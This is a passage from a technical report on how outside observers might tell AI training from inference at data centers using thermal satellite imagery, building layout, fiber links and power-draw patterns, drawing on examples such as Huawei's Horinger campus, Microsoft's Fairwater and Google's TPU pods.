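The rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, the district that contains the campus, so it may not match Huawei's buildings. It also measures how many racks are occupied, not how many are switched on. Epoch AI's figure for the three buildings judged to be running is 170 MW. It would be about 225 MW if Huawei had filled every rack and about 112 MW if it had filled half. Fringes on some of the fans are consistent with any of these three figures.

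Estimating the number of chips from power adds more uncertainty. Cottier and Bye estimate that the running buildings have 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They expect the campus to serve a variety of users, and according to Huawei's documents, its servers are designed for both training and inference. The images therefore show fairly well when Huawei brought the buildings into use, but not what kind of work began then.

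### What a thermal camera measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The total for each square meter is

M = ε × σ × T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power), and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. A thermal camera measures part of this radiation, from which software estimates the temperature. Bare metal has a low emissivity and can look much colder than it is.

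The air between the ground and the satellite also affects the reading. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating temperatures in cities, compared its simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat satellite image. The pattern of warm and cool areas was similar, but the absolute temperatures differed, possibly because the Landsat image lacked corrections for calibration, atmosphere and emissivity. An analyst can usually be more confident about which of two identical, adjacent chillers is warmer than about the exact temperature of either.

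Even a perfect temperature reading would not give the site's power, because only a small part of the heat leaves as radiation. Suppose a site has 10,000 square meters of cooling equipment at 40°C and its surroundings are at 20°C. With an emissivity of 1, the equipment radiates about 126 watts per square meter more than the surroundings, or 1.3 MW in total. If the computers draw 100 MW, nearly all the rest leaves in moving air and evaporated water. The temperature of the equipment also depends on the airflow, because the same heat warms twice as much air by half as many degrees. If the fans speed up as the computers work harder, the temperature may hardly change.

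Resolution determines whether a camera can pick out the cooling equipment. Landsat records surface temperature in pixels about 100 meters wide. A block of cooling towers 20 meters by 10 meters would fill 2% of one pixel, so a block 10°C warmer than its surroundings would raise that pixel's average by about 0.2°C. HotSat-2, a satellite owned by the London company SatVu, has 3.5-meter pixels, so the same block would cover about 16 of them.

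SatVu launched its thermal satellite HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026. In early May the company released images of energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia, and it interpreted one as showing an Indian refinery running at reduced capacity, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*. The satellite had begun commercial operations by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

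Landsat returns to a site every 16 days. SatVu said in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* that it eventually hoped to offer 20 visits a day, but that requires a full constellation, and eoPortal, a satellite reference site, describes a planned fleet of seven. In January 2026, SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promised investors monitoring around the clock, "regardless of weather". But thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, and SatVu had no working satellite at the time because HotSat-1 had failed in December 2023.

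Sunlight is another source of error because it also warms the roofs of empty buildings. One paper reported that data centers had raised land surface temperatures by up to 9°C, but the blogger Andy Masley thinks the warming is almost certainly due to the surfaces of the buildings and would be the same for a Walmart. Fortune (2026) reported that some independent researchers had objected similarly, saying that much of the effect comes from building on land that used to have vegetation. An analyst can reduce this error by using images taken at night, which SatVu's cameras can provide, and by comparing a building with an idle one next to it or with its own temperature before it opened.

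### Turbines and a Bitcoin mine

The clearest published thermal evidence comes from images of gas turbines. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a flight over xAI's first Memphis site. Thermal images indicated that 33 of the site's 35 turbines were giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). This was evidence that the company was running turbines it had no permit for, rather than just storing them.

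The photographer on that flight used a handheld thermal camera. The reporter Evan Simon tried the same thing with a drone at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and describes his methods in Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* presents the footage, from late January 2026, as showing the company running turbines without a permit. According to Floodlight, the plant exists only to power xAI's data center, so the running turbines are also good evidence that the data center was drawing power.

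Turbines are easy to detect by their heat because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air. A chiller or cooling tower may be only a few degrees warmer than its surroundings, so it is harder to detect, especially from a satellite, which is much farther away than a drone.

SatVu's main example for data centers is a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company published a 3.5-meter thermal image of the site and said that warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards made clear which parts were active and which were dormant (SatVu, 2025). It described the image as showing activity in near real time, but the image was probably about two years old. HotSat-1 most likely took it in 2023, according to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's announcement doesn't include temperatures or the mine's power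 use that day, so readers can't check how well the warm areas matched the load.

The transformers may be a better guide to load than the chillers. The heat from a transformer's windings rises with the square of the current, so half the current produces a quarter of the heat. But a transformer also gives off some heat whenever it is switched on, whatever the load, and it can take hours to warm up or cool down.

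Rockdale also shows how similar a mine and an AI site can look in a thermal image. Both have rows of warm cooling equipment and a hot substation. A mine also has good reason to run day and night, since its machines earn nothing when off, although its owner may shut them down when electricity is expensive. Ordinary photographs might help distinguish the two by showing whether a site has backup generators, which a mine's owner has less reason to buy because an outage costs the mine only lost income. But Epoch AI has found that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power, so a lack of generators is becoming weaker evidence of a mine. Company records are often a better way to tell the two apart.

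### Comparing cooling with a known load

To estimate load from heat, an analyst would need to calibrate the method with thermal images of a working data center and power meter readings taken at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal imaging of operating data centers for future research.

*A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the Marconi100 supercomputer's records of computing heat, outdoor temperature and electricity used for cooling. The correlation between computing heat and cooling power was 0.224, whereas it would be 1 if cooling power were always a fixed fraction of computing heat. A straight-line relationship with computing heat therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in cooling power.

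The researchers then simulated the system, including how long the air, the liquid coolant and the building itself take to warm up. In their model, a cooling unit responds to temperature instead of directly to the computers' power. One version of the controls switches a unit fully on above an upper temperature limit and off below a lower one. Another moves it through fixed stages, such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. With staged controls, the average error in predicted cooling power was 23.5 kW, compared with 95.8 kW when they assumed a fixed fraction. The simulation also had a similarly low correlation, 0.282. Weather, stored heat and simple controls can therefore explain most of the weak relationship.

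Because of these controls, a satellite image may show a chiller switched off while the servers it cools are busy, and two images may show it running at the same stage under different loads. Large sites have many units, which should average out some of these effects.

Ngwerume and colleagues compared computing heat with the electricity used to remove it, not with the temperature of any outdoor surface, so their result doesn't directly test thermal imaging. Over a long enough period, the heat leaving a building has to match the heat produced inside, however much electricity the cooling uses. The correlation may also be low partly because the supercomputer's load didn't vary much. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat busy cooling equipment as a direct measure of computing load.

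### Whether steady heat indicates training

Training runs continue through the night while demand from users falls, so an observer might suspect training at a site that is equally warm at noon and at midnight. Heat could plausibly reveal only this difference between day and night power use, because power rises and falls with each training step far too fast to show up as changes in temperature.

A simple calculation shows why. If the coolant and the building respond to a change in load with a time constant τ, a regular fluctuation that repeats every P seconds keeps only this fraction of its original size:

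1 / √(1 + (2πτ / P)²)

Suppose the time constant τ is ten minutes. A fluctuation that repeats every second shrinks by a factor of about 3,800, so a 30% swing in power becomes a swing of less than 0.01% in the heat leaving the building. A daily cycle keeps more than 99.9% of its size. Real systems have several time constants, but no plausible values would preserve the one-second cycle.

Seeing the daily cycle requires images from different times of day, but many satellites pass over a place at about the same local time on every visit. A hundred images taken at noon could make an inference site look steady even if its load halved every night. The analyst would also have to correct for the weather on each visit, because night images are cooler even when the load hasn't changed, and an evaporative tower works differently in dry and humid air.

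Even if a site's heat output really is steady, the site may not be used for training. A company that serves users in many time zones can have fairly constant demand, and it can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. Bitcoin mines often give off steady heat too. A training site also cools down between runs and when a long failure stops the job, so a site with uneven heat could still host an important run.

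Suppose 90% of training sites show steady heat over a month of images, and so do 60% of other busy sites. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a site was used for training should raise that to only 60% after seeing steady heat. Nobody has measured these percentages, and the benefit would be smaller if more of the other sites were steady. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that it would probably be difficult to classify what chips are doing even from their power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to evade detection. Heat contains less information than power consumption because changes in heat are delayed and smoothed.

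A lack of heat can be much stronger evidence, because a large training run can't take place in a cold building. If a building's coolers and transformers were no warmer than those of an idle neighbor on several clear nights, an observer could reasonably conclude that no large run was under way at those times. The observer would first have to know where the building releases its heat, which is difficult with designs like Amazon's that have no obvious outdoor fans.

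## Building layout and network links

A building full of busy accelerators could hold one cluster networked for a single training run or hundreds of groups that serve users independently, and its chillers would look the same either way. Analysts therefore examine how a site's halls are arranged and connected, because training moves far more data between accelerators than ordinary cloud work does. But companies now serve their largest models on fast networks too, and most of a network is indoors or underground.

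### Why training needs fast links

In synchronous training, one slow link can delay the exchange of gradients and leave all the other GPUs idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The traffic also comes in bursts. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) shows bursts that last less than a millisecond and use a link's full capacity, so a network built for average traffic would still delay the training run.

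Accelerators exchange more than gradients during training, and some ways of dividing the work among them need much more communication than others. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across several accelerators, which have to combine their results in every layer, many times per step. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialized subnetworks, or "experts". The experts are on different accelerators, so tokens constantly travel between them. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators some consecutive layers, and each group passes on only the output of its last layer. Data parallelism, which averages gradients between complete copies of the model, can work with one exchange per step.

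NVIDIA recommends data and pipeline parallelism between data centers because they tolerate delay, and advises against tensor or expert parallelism over such distances. Demand for fast links inside a data center is growing because developers of frontier models have converged on mixture-of-experts designs. According to NVIDIA, these designs need less computation per token, so communication increasingly determines how efficiently the models train.

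### Links from the rack to another city

The shortest links are the fastest. At Microsoft's Fairwater sites, each rack holds up to 72 GPUs, and Microsoft puts the bandwidth between them at 1.8 terabytes per second. Between racks it is 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second. Links within a rack are thus 18 times as fast, or nine times if the 1.8-terabyte figure adds both directions together. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) points out that some manufacturers count bandwidth that way.

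Google's tightly linked groups of chips, called pods, are much larger. A pod of Ironwood TPUs has 9,216 chips, which would fill 144 racks at 64 to a rack. Each chip has six direct links of 100 gigabytes per second. Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 384 accelerators, according to a list of standard hardware in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

A slower network joins these groups across a building or campus. Google's Virgo network, for example, can connect 134,000 TPUs. Google has also trained models across separate data centers for years. *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra synchronously on pods in several data centers, with data parallelism between pods. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same arrangement for the successor model, with pods of 8,960 TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues report that the later run achieved a "goodput" of 93%, meaning it lost only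 about 7% of its potential progress to failures and recovery. Google did not publish the distances between the data centers, though Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the buildings as nearby.

The longest links run between cities. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fiber, and Google Cloud advertises that it can join more than a million TPUs across several sites into one training cluster.

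| Link | What it carries in a training run | Published example | Possible trace outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | Parts of a single calculation | 72 GPUs in a Fairwater rack | None |
| Across a building | Parts of a calculation, gradients | One network for all the GPUs at a Fairwater site | Several stories, closely spaced halls |
| Between buildings | Mainly gradients | Google's Gemini 2.5 run | Trenches and ducts during construction |
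| Between cities | Gradients, or less frequent updates | Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta | Fiber routes in permits, contracts with fiber companies |

### Why Fairwater has two stories

Microsoft's Fairwater is the best-documented case of a building designed around its network. Microsoft put the racks on two floors so that every GPU could reach every other with as little cable as possible. Microsoft says each rack connects to racks above or below it as well as to its neighbors.

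A second floor can shorten the longest cable by more than a quarter. Suppose the racks need 40,000 square meters. On one floor, a square hall would be 200 meters on a side, and a cable following the aisles from corner to corner would be 400 meters long. On two floors, the hall would be 141 meters on a side and the longest cable about 283 meters, plus a few meters between floors. Signals in fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so the shorter route saves roughly 0.6 microseconds each way. That is tiny compared with a one-second training step, but tensor and expert parallelism use the network many times within a step. Microsoft says shorter cables also improve bandwidth, reliability and cost.

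An analyst can estimate a building's height from its shadow. If the cooling already suggests that a building is full of accelerators, a second story is modest evidence that the owner wanted a large cluster. Without that context, height means little, because companies also build upward where land is expensive, and one of Huawei's three-story buildings at Horinger has no visible cooling equipment. Closely spaced halls are just as ambiguous, because neighboring buildings can share a substation and a security fence whether or not they share a network.

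Fairwater Atlanta also lacks the on-site generation and battery backup for GPUs that analysts expect to see. Microsoft judged the local grid capable of 99.99% availability, or less than an hour of outages a year, and said it left out the backup to lower costs and speed up construction. An observer might instead read the missing generators as a sign of training, since a training run can restart from a saved copy of the model after an outage, while people using a live service notice an outage immediately.

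Microsoft does not reserve the site for training either. It says in its engineering account that the design is well suited to training frontier models but was also built to adapt to other work, including serving customers around the world. It lists OpenAI, its own AI teams and its Copilot products among the users. One of its managers nevertheless describes the connected sites as running "one complex job". That may be true during a large training run, but it can't be true all the time if the same GPUs also serve customers.

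Google describes its network similarly. Siman-Tov and Singh call the design "campus-as-a-computer" and attribute it partly to training outgrowing the power and space of a single data center. They also designed the network to serve models. These documents are promotional, but their claims of flexibility are plausible, because an operator that can move accelerators between training and inference wastes less money on idle ones.

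### Trenches, ducts and permits

Cables between buildings usually run through underground ducts. Images taken during construction may show a trench between halls, but little is visible after crews fill it in and pave over it. A trench shows that something connects the halls, but builders also dig trenches for power lines, water pipes and ordinary internet cables.

A link between cities leaves more paperwork. Epoch AI notes that companies typically bury long-distance fiber along major highways, at about $53,000 per kilometer, and that arranging permits for a route through several states is complex. These permits can show which places a cable connects and when the work took place. A new route between two AI campuses with the same owner would be good evidence that the owner wants to move a lot of data between them.

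A fiber permit is a poor guide to how much data a link will carry. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51.2 terabits per second in total. A cable can hold hundreds of fibers, and a duct could contain one cable or several. The owner may also start by using only a few of the fibers.

Some links require no new digging, so an observer who relied on recent permits would miss them. Microsoft says it built part of the fiber for its AI network and repurposed other cables it had acquired years earlier. The network's published size, 120,000 miles of fiber, does not show where the cables run or how long the routes are. Telecommunications companies usually count each fiber in a cable separately, so 120,000 miles could mean 500 miles of a cable with 240 fibers, or a much longer route with fewer.

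Contracts can reveal a company's general plans. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Microsoft's deals with fiber companies at more than $10 billion. That much spending suggests Microsoft wanted its data centers to work together, but the total doesn't show which sites it was connecting or what work the links were for.

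### Switches and configuration

Photographs of the outside of a data center don't show its switches, the cables between its racks or how the operator has configured them. The configuration matters because the same hardware can be one large machine or many small ones. Google's pods use optical switches, which redirect beams of light with tiny mirrors within milliseconds, to connect blocks of 64 TPUs. The operator can combine blocks from anywhere in the pod. An Ironwood pod, which has 144 blocks, could run a single job, four jobs of 2,048 TPUs each with 16 blocks to spare, or many jobs of one block each. Even photographs of every cable inside the building would not show which of these the pod was running.

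### How much data two sites exchange

The capacity a link between sites needs depends on the size of the model and how often the sites exchange updates. If a model has a trillion parameters and each gradient value takes up two bytes, the full set of gradients is 2 terabytes (TB). Each site can first combine the gradients from its own accelerators, so only one set has to cross the link in each direction, however many accelerators the sites have.

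If the sites exchange gradients at every step and a step takes five seconds, they need

2 TB × 8 = 16 terabits (Tbit)

16 Tbit / 5 s = 3.2 Tbit/s

That would use four of the 64 channels on one pair of fibers. The calculation assumes the sites can send data throughout the step, while the accelerators are computing. If the accelerators had to finish computing first, and the exchange could add only 5% to that time, or 0.25 seconds, the sites would need 64 Tbit/s, which would still require only two pairs of fibers.

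Suppose instead that each site trains on its own for 100 steps before it exchanges an update of the same size, and sends the data over the whole interval:

16 Tbit / (100 × 5 s) = 0.032 Tbit/s, or 32 Gbit/s

The link then needs only a twenty-fifth of one channel. Traffic between two sites in one training run could therefore be anywhere from 32 Gbit/s to 64 Tbit/s, a 2,000-fold range, and any of these amounts would fit in a cable that a large data center might have anyway. An observer could rule out a joint run by showing that the sites had no adequate connection, but this would require a complete map of the fiber between them.

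Each link needs somewhat more capacity as the number of sites grows. If N sites pass gradients around a ring, each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the full set of gradients. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, so eight sites in the first example would need 5.6 Tbit/s on each link.

Distance between data centers adds little time to a training step. NVIDIA measured a 21-millisecond round trip between sites about 1,000 kilometers apart, which is 0.4% of a five-second step.

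### Experiments on training across sites

In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter language model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. It combined gradients within each data center before exchanging them, and split the exchange into pieces that could travel while the GPUs were computing. The run was more than 96% as fast as one using the same number of GPUs in a single building. The two sites still exchanged gradients at every step, so the method doesn't sacrifice model quality. But the experiment was far smaller than a frontier run, since 3,072 GPUs would fill only 43 racks at 72 to a rack.

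Other researchers reduce the number of exchanges. In a method called DiLoCo, M sites start from the same parameters, θ₀, and each trains its own copy for many steps. The sites then average the changes in their parameters:

Δ = [(θ₀ − θ₁) + … + (θ₀ − θ_M)] / M

where θ₁ to θ_M are the parameters that the sites have reached. A second update rule treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to produce the parameters for the next round.

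The drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing power. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold reduction. The original DiLoCo researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

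*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets sites train a model together without keeping pace with one another. Each group of accelerators sends one of 24 fragments of its model at every step, and a central program merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result without waiting for slow or broken groups. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers with one-second steps, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s to keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s with updates compressed to four bits per value.

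The new method produced models of similar quality to those from conventional training. A model with 9 billion parameters averaged 68.0 on text tests with the new method and 67.8 with conventional training. On image tests, it averaged 55.3 and 56.2, respectively. These results look better than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of using eight sites would suggest, although the largest model compared was still small.

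The group also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with accelerators in four regions of the United States. Douillard's summary for Google DeepMind, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports that the links between regions carried only 2–5 Gbit/s and that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. The paper itself calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. Its experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips. The larger chip counts in its charts, up to 2.4 million, come from simulated hardware failures.

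Training runs over the public internet are also far smaller than frontier runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest had used about one-thousandth of the computation of leading models such as Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that these projects could gather enough accelerators this decade. Covenant AI has since trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, using a network with about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data center.

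For companies that own large data centers, the limits are less severe. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run for a 72-trillion-parameter model, spread over 23 sites near power plants with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect the sites at 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second. Exchanging gradients would take about 0.22 seconds for every five seconds of computing. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

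This calculation suggests that neither cost nor physics confines a frontier training run to one site, but it is only theoretical. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure, and a future training method might need faster communication than those links can provide.

### Dense networks for serving models

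Fast links between chips are limited evidence of training, because large mixture-of-experts models are also difficult to serve without them. Any chip may have to send a token to an expert on any other chip while a user waits for the answer.

Google designed its TPU 8i for serving models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes pods of up to 1,152 of these chips. In a 1,024-chip pod with the layout Google uses for training, data might have to pass through 16 links to get from one chip to another. The TPU 8i's layout cuts that maximum to seven. A densely linked rack or pod is therefore not evidence of training.

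Training and inference networks still differ in how many chips they connect. TPU 8t, the training version, comes in pods of 9,600 chips, and the Virgo network joins many of those pods. A model copy that needed 1,152 accelerators would fill 16 racks of 72 and draw about 2.2 MW at Fairwater's 140 kW per rack. Fairwater Atlanta's 636 MW of IT power is enough for nearly 300 such copies, which would not need to exchange data with one another. A company that planned only to serve models would therefore have little reason to pay for a high-speed network connecting every accelerator on such a site.

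An inspector who confirmed that a site had such a network would have fairly good evidence that the owner had wanted the option of training, but not of what the site was doing at the time. An outside observer can't see the network. The second story at Fairwater is about the closest thing to visible evidence in the published designs, and its purpose wasn't evident until Microsoft explained it.

### Runs that span several campuses

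Google's sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, are about 15 miles apart, close enough to share a training run too large for any one of them. SemiAnalysis examined satellite images of the area and reported that Google was upgrading the sites with high-bandwidth fiber.

As of June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the eastern campus at Council Bluffs had 160,000 H100-equivalents, Omaha 140,000 and Papillion 80,000. None of these is close to the largest sites in the world, but together they have 380,000, slightly more than the largest single site, Fairwater Atlanta, had in October 2025. A signal takes about 0.12 milliseconds to travel the 15 miles (24 kilometers) from one to another, so the distance would not be an obstacle to synchronous training.

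None of this proves that Google trains one model across all three campuses. The fiber could also carry stored data, backups or users' requests, and Google could run a separate job at each site. An analyst can reasonably use the combined capacity as an upper limit on a joint run if they state that the connection is an assumption. Counting each campus alone is also an assumption, and may be the less plausible of the two, because Google has already trained models across several data centers.

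The same problem applies over longer distances. Microsoft says its sites in Wisconsin and Georgia can be used together to train one model, so a distance of several hundred miles between two campuses no longer rules out a joint training run.

### Distance from users

Training can generally go wherever land and power are cheap. Contrary to a common rule of thumb, inference doesn't have to be near users either for most uses of a language model.

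Even for a user on the opposite side of the world from a data center, 20,000 kilometers away, a round trip at the speed of light in fiber takes only about 200 milliseconds. The latency NVIDIA measured between Chicago and Ashburn was about twice the theoretical minimum for that route, which suggests that the longer trip would take about 400 milliseconds in practice. That is about 4% of the roughly ten seconds a model needs to write a long answer.

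Siman-Tov and Singh's low-latency requirement for serving models applies to the network between chips within a data center, where delays accumulate. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and its accelerators exchange data once per layer for each token. A 1,000-token answer then involves 60,000 exchanges, and ten extra microseconds in each would add 0.6 seconds. The finished tokens stream continuously to the user, so the delay from distance adds to the response time only about once.

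Distance matters more for voice conversations and software that makes many short requests in sequence. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, 200 sequential requests would add ten seconds of network delay. Some customers may also have to keep their data within a particular country. These are good reasons to put some inference close to users, but they apply to only part of the demand.

Large training sites are not always remote. One of Microsoft's Fairwater sites is near Atlanta, and xAI built its Colossus 1 training cluster in Memphis. Microsoft built its second Fairwater site far from the first because of the availability of land and power. Epoch AI finds that many new AI data centers are near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and South, but a company would look for both whether it wanted to train models or serve them.

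Location is therefore most informative for small sites. A company that puts a few megawatts of accelerators in the middle of an expensive city probably wants to be near particular users, since land is cheaper elsewhere. A campus with hundreds of megawatts in open country is probably there for the power, which both training and inference need.

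## Power use over hours and over seconds

Two sites with the same buildings, chips and network can draw electricity in different patterns if one trains a model and the other serves users. Mughees and colleagues compare training to a large, fairly constant industrial load, which describes its hourly averages. They also report that when the computation pauses, a training site's power can fall from nearly full to an idle level of 20–25% within seconds.

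Take a site that draws 100 MW while its accelerators compute and 70 MW while they exchange gradients. If computing takes 0.7 seconds of each one-second step, the average power is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MW

An hour contains 3,600 of these steps, so average power is nearly the same from hour to hour. Even if the power in each step varied at random by 5%, the hourly average would vary by only 5% / √3,600, or less than 0.1%. A chart of hourly readings would show a flat line at 91 MW, even though the power dropped by 30 MW and recovered every second.

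### Cycles within a training run

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes rare power readings from a large production training run on racks of H100 servers. The readings cover only a few minutes and have no scale in megawatts, but they show how quickly power use fluctuated. Most of the fluctuation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds.

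A cycle of about one second is therefore typical but not universal. Choukse and colleagues found that the time between drops in power ranges from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on job size. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) used the same readings to test a power supply and found that the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart. An analyst who looked only for a one-second cycle could miss the strongest regular feature of such a run.

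Faster and slower changes accompany the main cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a ripple of 5 to 30 cycles per second during the computing phase. The slower changes come from checkpoints, the copies of the model that the system saves in case of a failure. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each checkpoint in the Llama 3 run required writing up to 4 gigabytes per GPU. The whole cluster pauses while it saves, so power falls sharply and then rebounds.

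### How far the power falls

The depth of the drop varies widely between models. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, trained three language models on a server with eight A100 GPUs and measured the GPUs' power every 0.1 seconds. At the end of each step, power fell to 75% of the GPUs' rated power for one model, 50% for another and 20%, the level of an idle GPU, for the third. In tests on H100 servers, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar pattern of high power interrupted by drops for deep neural networks, but nearly flat power for small image classifiers.

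Patel and colleagues also examined production clusters at a large cloud provider. Training clusters used up to 97% of the power the operator had set aside for them, and clusters that served users peaked at 79%. Training clusters peaked higher because the accelerators in a training job reach their peak power together, while separate copies of a model serving users usually do not.

An outside observer would have trouble using those percentages, because they depend on how much power the operator has set aside. The manufacturer's rating is a poor substitute for that figure. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of a server with eight H100s while it trained models with its GPUs almost fully busy. The server never drew more than about 8.4 kW, 18% below its rating of 10.2 kW. Measured against its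 rating, a training server would appear to have nearly as much spare power as the inference clusters.

The speed of the changes is more useful. In the production training clusters, power changed by as much as 37.5% of provisioned capacity within two seconds, compared with 9% for inference. Even over 40 seconds, the largest increase in the inference clusters was 11.8%. This is the clearest published contrast from real clusters, though it comes from one company and predates the newest hardware. The meters took a reading only every two seconds, so they may have missed the full size of the training swings.

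The drop matters to an outside observer only if it happens across the whole cluster at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale test of this at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2 to 16 servers, each with four H100s, and recorded power every 0.1 seconds. The fluctuation in total power grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, as it should when their power use rises and falls together. If the servers had varied independently, it would have grown with the square root of their number.

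That measure of fluctuation covered each job from start to finish, including about three minutes of start-up, so it does not isolate the training steps. Other parts of a job can cause larger changes in power. In the researchers' other training job, 16 servers trained an image-generating model, and their total power ranged from about 12 to 48 kW. The largest changes came when the software paused training to test the model's output.

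For a much larger run, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swing from the power of a single GPU. An H100 draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 watts when idle, and about 10% of the incoming electricity is lost on the way to the chip. The swing at the grid connection is then

(700 − 100) / 0.9 ≈ 667 watts per GPU

or 66.7 MW for 100,000 GPUs. Not all of this appears at the step cadence itself. If computing takes 80% of each step, the power at that frequency rises and falls around the average by

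(2 × 66.7 / π) × sin(0.8π) ≈ 25 MW

and the rest appears at multiples of the frequency. These figures are close to an upper limit, because they assume that every GPU goes idle at the same moment. Developers try to avoid that by exchanging gradients while the accelerators are still computing, although Choukse and colleagues report that most jobs still have a significant pause at the end of each step.

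### Ko and Zhu's model

Researchers who need a longer power record than companies have published often use a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Ko and Zhu built it to study whether AI data centers could set off oscillations across a power grid. In their model, training step i lasts

Tᵢ = 1 / [f₀ × (1 + ξᵢ)]

seconds. Here f₀ is the step cadence, which stays the same throughout a run and lies between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second. The random term ξᵢ makes the length of each step vary by about 10%. Power is high for 55–80% of the step and then drops by an average of 30% while the accelerators exchange results. Both power levels vary by about 5% from one step to the next.

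The model treats fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular task, separately. Fine-tuning jobs cycle more slowly, 0.3 to 0.7 times per second, and their power use drops much further, by 80%, but they involve fewer GPUs and draw less power in total.

Ko and Zhu took these values from earlier measurements and grid reports because operators had not released power data for the newest sites. Their one-second cycle is therefore an assumption, and studies that use the model do not provide independent evidence for it. The 30% drop is plausible for a whole cluster, given the 37.5% change Patel and colleagues recorded, but it is much smaller than the 80% Jensen and colleagues report for an H100. Dips 22 seconds apart are well outside the model's range.

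The model also leaves out inference, which Ko and Zhu considered a small, intermittent load confined to separate low-power equipment. That description no longer fits inference at sites like Fairwater. Kimpson and colleagues therefore had to write their own model of inference.

### Inference over seconds and over a day

A single copy of a model can draw power unevenly, with a spike each time it processes a new prompt. But requests reach different copies at different times, so the spikes mostly cancel out. If 400 copies each vary independently by 30%, their total power draw varies by only 30% / √400, or 1.5%. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise concludes that inference does not cause the repeated, facility-wide fluctuations that training does. One copy of a very large model might run on hundreds of accelerators working in step, but these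 are still a small part of a large site.

The copies' power use does rise and fall together over a day, because many of their users are awake at the same times. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW inference facility using request patterns published by Microsoft. The load rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., and was higher on weekdays than at weekends.

The same researchers simulated a 10 MW facility that ran a mixture of training and fine-tuning jobs. In both cases they scaled up their measurements of individual servers and did not meter an actual facility. They also calculated the load minute by minute, so their results can't show what happens within seconds. They are still useful for comparing the two kinds of facility over longer periods:

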